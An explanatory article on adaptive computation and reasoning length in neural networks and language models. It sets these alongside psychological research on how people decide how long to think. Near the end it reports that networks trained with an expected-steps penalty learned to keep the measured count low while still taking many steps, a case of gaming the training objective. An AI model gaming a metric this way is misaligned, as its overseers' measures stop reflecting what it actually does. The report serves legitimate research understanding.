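# Do AI systems regulate their own effort? Adaptive computation and reasoning length

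## What separates regulating effort from taking more steps

A neural network uses adaptive computation when it does more computation on some inputs than on others. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and a standard network runs the same series every time. Some adaptive networks have a part that learns when to halt, and others can answer from an intermediate layer without running the later layers. The best-known examples today are reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, and write much more of it for some questions than for others.

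The companies that sell reasoning models describe this behaviour in words borrowed from human effort. Anthropic's developer guide, *Steering thinking*, says the model "decides for itself whether to think and how much", and OpenAI's equivalent, *Reasoning models*, describes its models as "thinking harder for complex tasks".

A system regulates its effort only if the amount of work it does depends on its own estimate of how likely it is to succeed and on what further work would be worth. Computing more on harder problems is weak evidence of this, because plenty of systems that estimate nothing, such as pocket calculators, do the same.

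### Why an ordinary network cannot work harder

A feed-forward network passes its input through a stack of layers once, from front to back. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are numbers learned in training, then adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Designers choose the number of layers and the width of each one before training, which fixes the number of multiplications. The network therefore does as many multiplications for a sharp photograph of a cat as for a blurred one.

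Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured computation by the number of layer-to-layer transformations, and objected that the experimenter has to settle this number in advance. Problems do not come with their cost written on them. His example was Fermat, who fitted a conjecture into a margin and left mathematicians three and a half centuries of work. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Networks*, call ordinary networks static, because their structure and parameters stay the same in use, and contrast them with dynamic networks, which adapt one or the other to the input. (Dynamic is a wider term than adaptive computation. A network could swap its parameters from input to input and still do the same amount of work on each.)

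Language models also use a fixed stack of layers. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model runs once through its layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, applies the same number of layers to every token, however predictable the token is (Mohammed, 2026, *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*).

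A standard language model can therefore do more work on a question only by writing more. A response of 2,000 tokens takes ten times as many passes through the layers as a response of 200. The model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches a cap set by the developer. The halting rule, which decides at each step whether computation stops or continues, is thus another next-token prediction, but we can't infer from this what the prediction depends on.

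### How training makes a reasoning model

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in that text. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, describes the trace as ordinary text that marker tokens set apart from the answer so that software can route it elsewhere. Users of commercial models usually don't see the trace, but they pay for it. OpenAI bills the hidden tokens as output and says a problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In a sample response in its guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and described them as "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond", as Willison (2024) quoted that day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

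*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, has them scored and is adjusted accordingly. The researchers gave the model questions with checkable answers and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model produced 16 outputs for each question. A program then checked each final answer against the known one or, for code, ran it against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and putting the reasoning between the right markers earned a further one.

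The adjustment depends on how each output did against the other 15. Its score, the advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the output's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the token choices in the right outputs more likely and those in the wrong outputs less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no output beats the mean and the question teaches nothing. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists mathematics and instruction following among the tasks that suit it.

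The reward in this recipe has no term for length or confidence, but the model's responses grew steadily longer during training, with a jump when the engineers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the result as a model that learns to "allocate more thinking time to problems". That is a stronger claim than the recipe supports, because the reward favours any habit that raises the share of right answers. The model could write at length whenever a question looks like competition geometry, or check again whenever some internal sign of an error turns up, and both habits would receive the same reward if they led to the same answers.

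Users can also change reasoning length through an effort setting such as low, medium or high. Ronacher shows that in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, the setting is a single line, such as "Reasoning: low", in the instructions placed before the user's text. Training has taught the models to respond to that line in a certain way. When someone switches from low to high and the reasoning trace grows, effort may well have been regulated, but by the person rather than the model.

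### Three meanings of "harder"

People who ask whether a model reasons longer on harder problems can mean quite different things by the last two words.

Problem complexity is the number of steps a stated procedure needs to solve a problem. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) had models add up lists of between 2 and 500 whole numbers, each from 0 to 100. Adding n numbers one after another takes n − 1 additions, a count that depends only on the list and the method, whichever model does the adding.

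Solve rate is how often a system gets a given problem right. Laber and colleagues measured it separately, by generating 100 random lists of each size and counting how many each model got right. As the title of *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) indicates, a logic problem that requires a lot of search by a formal solving program is not necessarily one that a language model gets wrong.

The self-estimate is the system's reported or internal estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Much of the subject's interest lies in cases where this estimate is wrong.

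Complexity, solve rate and self-estimate can give different ratings of the same problem's difficulty. Summing a column of forty two-digit numbers is complex, since it takes 39 additions, yet a patient adult will usually get it right and will expect to. In an old riddle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Finding the price of the ball takes about two lines of algebra, but somebody in a hurry says ten cents and feels sure of it, when the answer is five. The riddle is therefore easy by complexity, hard by that person's solve rate, and easy by self-estimate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* explains this sort of lapse by the ease with which an answer comes, which in hurried reasoning can create an illusion that the answer is correct.

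Some researchers measure difficulty in ways that mix these meanings. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the length of the shortest reasoning that is enough for a particular model to reach the right answer, so the measure counts steps but depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) includes two candidate measures, accuracy averaged over several models and the average number of tokens the models generate. The token measure would be circular here, since problems that get longer traces would count as harder by definition, though it may be useful for other purposes. Averaging accuracy over models obscures differences in which problems are hard for each model.

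### A sum, and a child who doubts it

A system can take more steps on longer problems without estimating its chances of success. In column addition, a child starts at the right, adds the two digits in the column, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the one if there is one, and moves left. Two-digit numbers take two rounds and ten-digit numbers take ten. A calculator that works digit by digit goes through the same rounds. For both, a plot of time against number of digits would show a neat rising line, because each stops only when no columns remain.

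Now suppose the child adds 467 and 258, gets 725, and feels she may have dropped a carry, so she does the sum again. The boy next to her gets the same answer to the same sum, has no doubts, and stops. The problem was equally complex for both children and both got it right, but she did twice the work because she doubted her answer.

A third pupil also checks his sum, but only because the teacher told the class to check every sum with a carry in it. From across the room, he looks like the girl. The difference would show if the teacher handed out sums without carries, or if someone told each of them that the answer was right. Being told this should stop the girl from checking, but not the boy if he is only following the rule.

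### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have a standard vocabulary for what the girl does. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, which does the work, such as adding or searching memory, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how that work is going. They compared the flow of information between the two levels to a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, because the meta-level receives information from the object level. Control is like speaking, because the meta-level starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. Control brings back no information on its own, so they treated monitoring as a logically independent component.

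Their main example was a student preparing for an exam. The student sets a target for how well she must know each item, which they called the norm of study. She then studies the item, judging how well she knows it as she goes, and stops when her judgement reaches the target. This halting rule depends on her estimate of her own knowledge.

The estimate does not have to be accurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students were told to study each item until they were certain they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49 per cent of the items. They overestimated their learning, but that estimate could still be what made them stop studying. So a badly calibrated model could still be regulating its effort, even if it does so poorly.

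Because monitoring and control are separate, a system can have either without the other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test of self-monitoring in language models, builds on this point. A system might receive accurate information about its own errors and change nothing, or it might apply the same policy to right and wrong outputs. Engineers can also connect monitoring to control from outside the model. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the attempts at a solution serve as the object level, while self-assessment signals and a learned control rule serve as the meta-level. The combined system may regulate effort well, but that would not show that the language model does so on its own.

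Regulation also involves a judgement of worth. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review a line of research that assigns each possible act of thinking a value of computation: the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the deliberation. For an exam question this comes to

value = (gain in the chance of being right × marks at stake) − cost of the time.

Suppose a question is worth 10 marks, and a minute spent on it could instead earn half a mark on other questions. If the minute raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.80, it adds 2 marks on average and is worth spending. If it raises the chance from 0.98 to 0.99, or from 0.01 to 0.02, it adds only a tenth of a mark and would be better used elsewhere. A good regulator would therefore spend little effort on hopeless problems as well as easy ones. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* makes the related point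 that, for language models, an allocator of computation should follow the marginal gain in accuracy. So "more tokens on harder problems" describes ideal effort regulation only over the middle of the difficulty range.

### Three accounts of a longer trace

Suppose a reasoning model writes 800 tokens on one problem and 8,000 on another. The difference could have three explanations, which correspond to the calculator, the pupil with the rule and the girl with the doubt.

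According to the **task-steps account**, a longer problem has more steps, and the model writes them down until none remain. If this is right, reasoning length should follow problem complexity. Two problems with the same number of steps should get traces of similar length, even when the model nearly always solves one and nearly always fails the other. Changing the model's confidence without changing the problem should not affect the length. However, the number of steps depends on the procedure, and the model may use a different procedure from the one the experimenter counted. A defender can reconcile the account with almost any result by proposing a new procedure afterwards, so the account can be tested only if someone specifies the procedure in advance.

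According to the **learned-mapping account**, training has tied recognisable kinds of prompt to typical lengths, so questions that look like olympiad mathematics get long traces and questions that look like small talk get short ones. If so, an observer should be able to forecast much of the length from the prompt alone. Surface changes should also affect length, so that an easy sum worded like a competition problem gets a long trace and a hard problem worded casually gets a short one. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, length should match complexity less closely. The progress of a particular attempt should matter little, because the length depends on how the question looks.

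On the self-estimate account, the model internally represents how likely it is to succeed, and it stops reasoning when that estimate, weighed against the value of going on, favours stopping. The account's distinctive predictions concern cases where the prompt stays the same. If the model answers one question many times, it should reason for longer in the runs where its estimate stays low, at least while more work looks likely to help. Length should follow the estimate even when the estimate is mistaken, so a model that is confidently wrong should stop early. And if an experimenter could raise or lower the estimate without changing the problem, the stopping point should move with it.

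Comparing easy and hard problems will rarely separate the three accounts, because the quantities they rely on tend to change together. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 times in 100 and one mistake ruins the answer. It will solve about 90 per cent of ten-step problems and about 37 per cent of hundred-step problems. If the model estimates its own accuracy reasonably well, it will also be less confident on the longer problems. Long problems also tend to be recognisable as long. All three accounts therefore predict longer traces on the hundred-step set.

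The accounts can also be true together, of different models or of different parts of one trace. The learned mapping and the self-estimate are the hardest to tell apart. A model might learn in training that it tends to fail at a certain kind of integral, and write more whenever it gets one. That habit maps a kind of prompt to a length, but it is arguably also a crude estimate of the model's own chances. Knowing that the habit came from training doesn't settle which it is, since the girl presumably learned to distrust her carries too. The accounts differ on what the stopping point depends on while the work is under way.

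## How people decide how long to think

A student learning vocabulary has to decide when she knows a word well enough to move on, and someone stuck on an exam question has to decide when to give up. Neither can know the result in advance, so both have to rely on some sign of how the work is going. Psychologists have proposed several halting rules for these decisions. They test the rules by timing people, asking how confident they are, and varying the rewards and penalties.

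### Studying until the gap closes

The discrepancy reduction model, which Dunlosky and Hertzog put forward in 1998, uses the halting rule of Nelson and Narens's exam student. She studies an item until she has closed the gap, or discrepancy, between how well she thinks she knows it and her target, called the norm of study. The model predicts that people will spend the most time on hard items, which take longer to reach the target, and that they will study for longer when they set a higher target. Dunlosky and Thiede (1998), in *What makes people study more?*, tested the second prediction in three experiments in which people prepared for a recall test at their own pace. They found that study time rose with the norm.

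Most of the early evidence fitted the model. Metcalfe (2002), in *Is Study Time Allocated Selectively to a Region of Proximal Learning?*, drew on a review of 19 published studies covering 46 combinations of task and participants. People spent more time on the harder items in 35 of these combinations and favoured the easy ones in none. But in nearly all of these studies, participants saw one item at a time and could study it for as long as they liked. Spending longer on a hard item didn't reduce the time available for the others, so they had little reason to be selective.

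The extra time may also achieve very little. Nelson and Leonesio (1988) compared study instructions that stressed speed with ones that stressed accuracy. People in the accuracy condition spent up to 10 seconds more on each item, mostly on the difficult ones, but remembered hardly any more. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect". Metcalfe and Kornell (2003) caution in *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time* that nobody knows whether those people would have learned more by spending the extra seconds on other items.

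The model also has a problem in principle, because a student who stops only on reaching the target would never stop studying an item they can't learn.

### Words just within reach

Metcalfe's rival account, the region of proximal learning, holds that people learn most from items slightly beyond what they already know. When time is short, they should therefore start with the easiest words they haven't yet learned and move on to harder ones as time allows.

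Metcalfe and Kornell tested this with 12 students at Columbia University and 144 English words to translate into Spanish. The computer showed three English words at a time, one easy, one medium and one difficult, and a student clicked on a word to see its translation. Each set of three stayed available for 5 seconds, 15 seconds, or as long as the student liked, up to a minute. The table shows the share of words that students recalled afterwards, excluding those they knew at the start.

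| Time for three words | Easy | Medium | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| 15 seconds | 64% | 22% | 2% |
| Up to 60 seconds | 71% | 23% | 4% |

The students usually clicked the easy word first but spent the most time on the medium one. Average time on a difficult word rose from 0.71 seconds in the shortest condition to 8.61 seconds in the longest, but recall of those words barely changed.

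In a second experiment, Metcalfe and Kornell set the study times themselves. Twelve other students saw the words one at a time, with 10 seconds for each word of one difficulty and 1 second for each of the rest. They recalled 32 per cent of all the words when the medium words got the extra time, 27 per cent when the easy words did, and 25 per cent when the difficult words did. Only the difference between the medium and difficult conditions was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with 12 people. A third experiment, which varied study time from 0 to 8 seconds, helps explain the pattern. Students learned easy words almost at once and then gained little, whereas their gains on medium words started smaller and lasted longer.

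These results show that the students' choices made sense, but they are weaker evidence that the students were monitoring themselves. The experimenters had told them that the easy word was always on the left and the difficult one on the right, so a student could have followed the layout. Metcalfe found that experts, both adults and 11- or 12-year-olds, spent their time on harder words than novices did. This is harder to explain by the layout, and it suggests that which words are within reach depends on the learner.

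This account needs a halting rule too. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people attend to how quickly they are learning. If J is a student's judgement of how well she knows a word, the quantity that matters is its rate of change,

judged rate of learning = dJ/dt.

A person studying a word continues while her rate of learning is high and stops when it nears zero or falls below a level that depends on what else she could be doing. The rate can reach zero because she has learned the word, because she has taken in all she can for now, or because she is getting nowhere. She may therefore stop with high or low confidence, and she doesn't keep studying an unlearnable word indefinitely. Biologists use a similar rule for foraging animals, which leave a patch when they start finding food more slowly.

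### What another minute is worth

Russell and Wefald (1991), two computer scientists, treated the choice to go on thinking as a decision like any other. Their general formula for the value of a computation c is

V(c) = E[U after c] − U now − cost of c,

where U is the expected worth of the best action the thinker can currently identify, and E marks an average over the ways the computation might turn out. Take a question worth 10 points, when each minute costs 1 point. A minute that lifts the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.97 gains 0.2 points, one that lifts it from 0.50 to 0.70 gains 2, and one that lifts it from 0.05 to 0.08 gains 0.3. As with the exam question earlier, only the middle case is worth the minute, and Metcalfe and Kornell's medium words are roughly where the formula would send a student who is short of time.

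The formula can mislead anyone who applies it one minute at a time. Suppose the minute that raises the chance from 0.05 to 0.08 also reveals an approach that would raise it to 0.60 in the next minute. The two minutes together gain 5.5 points and use up 2, but someone who judged the first minute alone would have quit. Oh and Gobet note in their review that later models account for the further computations that a computation makes possible. They also describe a model of memory by Callaway and colleagues (2024), in which the feeling of knowing an answer helps a person decide whether to keep searching for it. People can only estimate what the next minute will bring, and they may base that estimate mostly on such feelings.

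### First answers and falling standards

Someone solving a problem, unlike someone learning a list, often thinks of an answer within seconds and has to decide whether to trust it. The psychologist Valerie Thompson called the signal that guides this decision the feeling of rightness. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define it as the "degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right".

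Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) asked people for a first answer and a rating of how right it felt, then let them reconsider. People whose first answer felt less right spent longer reconsidering and were more likely to change it. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (Thompson and colleagues, 2013) links this feeling to how quickly the first answer came. In two experiments with logical inferences and probability problems, faster answers felt more right, and that feeling predicted how much people rethought. People gave the rating before they reconsidered, so the extra time can't have caused it.

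In *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, Rakefet Ackerman (2013) studied what happens after people have been thinking for a while. Ackerman gave 44 students puzzles that asked for one word to go with three others, such as apple for pine, crab and sauce. A confidence scale appeared three seconds into each puzzle and again every 15 seconds. Half the students also had a "don't know" button.

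Students grew more confident as they worked on a puzzle, but the answers that took longest ended with the lowest confidence. Ackerman explains this with the diminishing criterion model, in which people accept less and less certainty as time passes. Ackerman sorted each student's puzzles into four groups by how long they took. In one condition, students kept working when their average confidence was 33 per cent at the start of puzzles in the second-quickest group, but handed in their answers at the same average confidence at the end of puzzles in the slowest group.

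The "don't know" button let students stop without submitting an answer. It was meant to test whether students had a fixed standard and submitted low-confidence answers after long thought only because they had run out of patience. Nineteen of the 22 students who had the button used it, after 57 seconds on average, yet they still submitted low-confidence answers after long thought. The results closely matched those of an earlier group who solved the same kind of puzzle without rating their confidence every 15 seconds, which suggests that the repeated ratings did not greatly change how people thought.

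Asher Koriat, who studies how people judge their own memory, offers another reason why slow answers come with low confidence. People treat ease of processing as a sign of success, so struggling makes them less sure. Ease is often a valid sign. Koriat (2008) had people study randomly paired words at their own pace, expecting that even small differences in how easily they learned a pair would predict later recall. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, objects that if people relied on ease alone, the correlation between time and confidence would be very strong. It tends to be moderate, and was −0.42 in one of Koriat's studies. Both processes probably operate. A correlation between long thinking and low confidence is therefore poor evidence of regulation unless someone measured confidence before the thinking ended.

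### Gathering evidence to a bound

The drift-diffusion model of quick perceptual choices includes a halting rule. In the model, a person takes in noisy evidence for two options, keeps a running total, and answers when the total reaches the bound for either option.

Someone might have to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each glimpse gives one vote, and she answers when one direction leads by three votes. If each vote is right 80 per cent of the time, she needs about 5 glimpses on average and answers correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the dots are less clear and each vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, the average rises to about 8 glimpses and her accuracy falls to 77 per cent. Waiting for a lead of five in this harder case would take her about 19 glimpses and raise her accuracy to 88 per cent.

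She never estimated how hard the unclear display was. She took longer over it because the votes kept cancelling out. A system with a fixed bound can therefore take longer on harder items, much as the calculator takes longer on longer sums, so any regulation has to lie in how the bound is set or moved. People do seem to adjust it. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites a substantial body of work in which people used information about their own decision process to change how certain they had to be before choosing. However, the paper mainly argues that a wrongly specified model can make ordinary evidence gathering look like a new kind of control.

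The dots also suggest why it might be sensible to lower the standard over time. A lead of three means 98 per cent accuracy on the clear display but only 77 per cent on the unclear one. A viewer who doesn't know which display she has can learn something from how long the lead took to build, because a slow lead probably came from poor evidence. At a given level of confidence, another glimpse of the unclear display also improves her chances by less, so after a long wait she may do well to settle for less certainty. Some versions of the model include this as a bound that collapses over time.

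### Giving up

Until recently these models explained little about why people give up. The diminishing criterion model includes a time limit, but someone who can see after ten seconds that a problem is hopeless has no reason to keep going until the limit. Ackerman therefore added a third rule in 2026, that people give up when their confidence falls below a minimum, whenever that happens.

The first experiment used verbal analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?". One part tested 42 Israeli undergraduates, and another tested 151 English speakers recruited online. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and opting out left the score unchanged, so submitting an answer raised the expected score only if it was more likely right than wrong. The undergraduates opted out of 13 per cent of the problems. Their average confidence was 30 per cent in the answers they withheld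 and 73 per cent in those they submitted. Only about 30 per cent of the withheld answers were correct, so they were right to withhold them.

Confidence in submitted answers fell as time passed, with an average within-student correlation of −0.37. For withheld answers, the correlation was 0.10, not distinguishable from zero, as a constant floor would predict. In the online sample, some people had a button marked "I don't know" and others had one marked as skipping the problem. The wording made no difference, so reluctance to admit ignorance probably isn't why people submit doubtful answers.

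The design limits what the study can show about saving time, because participants had to choose an answer and rate it before they could opt out. They took slightly longer over the answers they withheld than over those they submitted, so their times show little sign of the quick abandonment that the value of computation would justify. In a pilot study, Ackerman let some people opt out without answering first, and they did so about as often.

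Across its three experiments, the 2026 paper also found that the floor did not change with the incentives, although people opted out more or less often. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) had found that it did change. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 10, their participants withheld more answers, including ones they felt surer of. A person maximising points would do the same, so if the newer finding holds up, people regulate this decision less flexibly than an ideal thinker would.

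In earlier data that Ackerman reviews, people opted out of about 25 per cent of word puzzles like the one about apples, and 55 per cent of the answers they submitted were correct. They opted out of just 7 per cent of misleading problems like the bat and ball, although only about 35 per cent of their answers were correct. People felt surer of their answers to the misleading problems even though they solved fewer of them, which suggests that the decision to give up depends more on confidence than on actual difficulty.

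### Effort and elapsed time

All of these experiments measure time, which is an imperfect measure of effort. Someone who spends a minute on a problem can be daydreaming for part of it. Slow typing also adds time without adding thought, which is one reason Ackerman used multiple-choice questions in 2026. Frequent switching to other windows was a reason to exclude a participant from that study. Its undergraduates averaged 30 seconds a problem and the comparable online group averaged 12, with success rates of 68 and 69 per cent. The two groups had different items in different languages, and the times don't show which group tried harder. The same caution applies when researchers compare human response times with a model's token counts.

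Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed a theory that treats effort as a quantity of its own. Cognitive control, in their sense, is whatever keeps a person on task when habit pulls the other way, as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. The expected value of control is

EVC = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of the control,

where the probabilities depend on which control a person applies and how strongly. As *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* explains, a control signal has an identity, which is the task it serves, and an intensity, which is how much control it calls for. Two people can therefore spend the same ten seconds on a problem at different intensities.

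According to the theory, this calculation takes place in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* that researchers still disagree about what the region does. Researchers can test the theory's predictions about behaviour without resolving this disagreement.

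One prediction is that people will try less hard when they think effort won't help, even if the reward is large. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies that varied both the reward people expected and how much trying harder would improve their chance of getting it (efficacy). People performed best when they expected both to be high.

How higher stakes should affect thinking time is less obvious. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, recent experiments have found that people respond faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when poor performance brings a penalty. Both can be sensible ways to earn more per minute. Borghans, Meijers and colleagues (2018), in *An economic approach to test-taking*, varied the incentives in a laboratory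 test and tracked what people would have answered at different times before and after they submitted. The chance of a right answer rose with time, and the curve had the same form whatever the incentive. The incentives changed how long people worked, apparently without making each minute more productive.

Some tasks also limit how hard a person can try. Metcalfe and Kornell quote Daniel Kahneman's 1973 remark that a person "simply cannot try as hard in a relatively easy task".

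### Four signs of effort regulation

These theories disagree about the exact rule, but together they suggest four things that an observer could look for from outside.

1. Time follows the person's own estimate, over and above objective difficulty. As with a model, the test is to hold the problem fixed while the estimate varies.

2. Time responds to stakes and deadlines. The response can be a shift from one item to another, as when students with only a few seconds keep to the easier words, and it need not be a longer time on everything. The person has to work out the adjustment from what is at stake. Slowing down because a teacher said "take your time" wouldn't count.

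3. Work ends when more thought promises little, so time should rise with difficulty and then fall again. People show this most clearly when they can choose among items. When they face one problem at a time, they often persist too long.

4. The standard for an acceptable answer falls with time. An observer needs estimates from during the work to see this, because final confidence alone could be low simply because the problem felt hard. The telling case is a level of confidence at which the person kept going early on and stopped later.

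## Networks that learn when to stop computing

Some networks contain a part that learns during training how many steps of computation to use on each input. Most of these designs build on adaptive computation time, the method Graves proposed in 2016. The networks are small, and their tasks are mostly puzzles such as adding numbers or finding a path through a maze. They are convenient for studying what a step count depends on, because an experimenter can often work out how many steps a puzzle needs and compare that with how many the network took.

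### How adaptive computation time works

Graves worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers, from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item. With adaptive computation time, it can update the state several times, using the same weights each time, before it moves on. After every update, a halting unit turns the state into a score between 0 and 1:

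h = σ(W · s + b),

where s is the state, W and b are numbers that the network learns, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The halting rule keeps a running total of the scores and stops at the first step where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, which puts the threshold at 0.99. (Since σ never quite reaches 1, a threshold of exactly 1 would rule out stopping after a single step.)

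The network then takes a weighted average of the states from all its steps, and does the same with its outputs. Each step before the last gets its own score as its weight. The last step gets the remainder, R, which brings the total weight to 1. The ponder cost of the item is N + R, where N is the number of steps.

| Scores | Running total | Halts at | Weights | Remainder | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
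| 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.1 | Step 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 1.3 | Step 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

If the output in the first example was 0.2 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after three, the final output would be (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.71.

Training minimises

prediction error + τ × ponder cost,

where τ sets the price of computation. Without a price, according to Graves, a network tends to go on for as long as it can.

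The ponder cost reduces the number of steps indirectly. Training makes small changes to reduce the total, but a small change to a score usually leaves N unchanged. Graves therefore treated N as fixed and let training shrink the remainder by raising the earlier scores. In the first example, raising the first score from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the remainder to 0.5 and the ponder cost to 3.5. If the first two scores keep rising, their sum eventually reaches 0.99 and the network stops at step 2.

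Prediction error usually pushes the other way, because early answers tend to be worse than later ones. In Graves's equations, training raises an earlier step's score if moving a little weight to it from the last step would increase the error by less than τ per unit of weight. If the error would increase by more than that, training lowers the score.

The training procedure comes close to calculating the value of computation, but it uses the correct answer to do so. After training, the halting unit can use only the current state, and its score can depend on anything in that state that correlated with useful extra steps during training.

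### Step counts in Graves's experiments

Graves tested the method on four kinds of puzzle and on ordinary text, training 20 networks for each value of τ. In the parity task, a network received 64 numbers at once, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Networks without adaptive computation had an error rate of almost 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With adaptive computation and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 per cent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps rose roughly linearly with the number of non-zero entries. Where τ was too high, errors rose steeply on the harder inputs while the number of steps barely changed.

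Addition gave the clearest result. The networks added numbers of up to five digits and solved the task at every value of τ that Graves tried. Those that used the fewest steps took about one more step for each extra digit, as in adding by hand, column by column.

Sorting lists of 2 to 15 numbers was harder. Adaptive computation cut the error from about 12 per cent to about 6 per cent, but the best networks needed around nine times as much computation.

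In the logic task, each input described a chain of one to ten operations such as AND and OR. Ordinary networks made a mistake in about 20 per cent of sequences, while adaptive ones with a τ of 0.01 or less made almost none. Yet some networks took more than ten steps over a single operation, the easiest case, and the number of steps rose gradually with the length of the chain only from five operations upwards. Graves suggests that the networks had learned to treat up to about five operations as one composite operation, and worked through longer chains in stages. That may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the results, so it is weak support for the task-steps account.

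In the text task, the networks predicted the next character of Wikipedia pages. Extra steps hardly improved the predictions. The networks took more steps at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. The character after a full stop is very easy to predict, because in this text it is always a space. Graves suspects the networks were using the time to prepare for the next word or clause.

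One passage contained two ID numbers, whose digits are essentially unpredictable. The network had high prediction error on these digits but took no extra steps. A good regulator would behave this way, but so would a learned mapping from inputs to step counts, because extra steps on strings of digits would rarely have improved predictions in training.

### The price of a step and the jump in the cost

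One well-known fault of adaptive computation time is that results depend heavily on τ, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose it. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, found that the best setting changed when they used a different kind of component to read the text.

The other fault is that the ponder cost jumps. Suppose the first two scores are 0.50 and 0.48. Their total is 0.98, so the network takes a third step, with a remainder of 0.02, and the cost is 3.02. If the second score rises to 0.49, the total reaches 0.99 and the network stops at step 2. The remainder is now 0.50 and the cost is 2.50. Training relies on the slope of the cost, which doesn't reflect such drops. Graves ignored the jumps in practice. An earlier version of the paper had described the cost as smooth, until colleagues pointed out the mistake.

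An obvious fix is to penalize the expected number of steps, which changes smoothly. Graves tried this, but the networks learned to keep the expected number low while still taking many steps. They gave the first step a score just below the threshold, scored the following steps at zero, and halted much later. For example, if the first step has a weight of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.02, the expected number of steps is only 1.18, even though the network took ten. The networks then made the values in the last state so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

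*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) avoids this by treating the stopping step as random. Each score becomes the probability of stopping at that step if the network reaches it. During training, a random draw puts most of the weight on a single step, so inflating a late state has little benefit. The prior, an assumption about how likely each number of steps is, makes each further step less likely by a constant factor, which has the same effect as a penalty per step.

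On a standard set of small photographs, the probabilistic version was about as accurate as Graves's method for the same amount of computation, so the jumps apparently did little harm there. Its main practical benefit was a simpler halting rule, which is to stop once the probability of stopping exceeds 0.5. Applying this rule to networks trained with Graves's method cut accuracy by at least 5 per cent. The experimenter still had to choose τ.

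Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the price as well. If λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n for a network that has got that far, the overall probability of stopping there is

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

With the same scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, PonderNet would stop at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.27 and at step 3 with probability 0.441, leaving a probability of 0.189 that it continues to a fourth step. It makes a random draw at each step and gives the answer from the step where it stops, without blending.

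PonderNet's training minimises

Σ pₙ × (error of the answer at step n) + β × KL(p ‖ prior).

The first part scores the answer at each step separately, so training gets some evidence about steps after the one where the network usually stops. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. The experimenter chooses that chance, λₚ, which makes the prior's average number of steps 1/λₚ. The weight β sets how much the second part counts.

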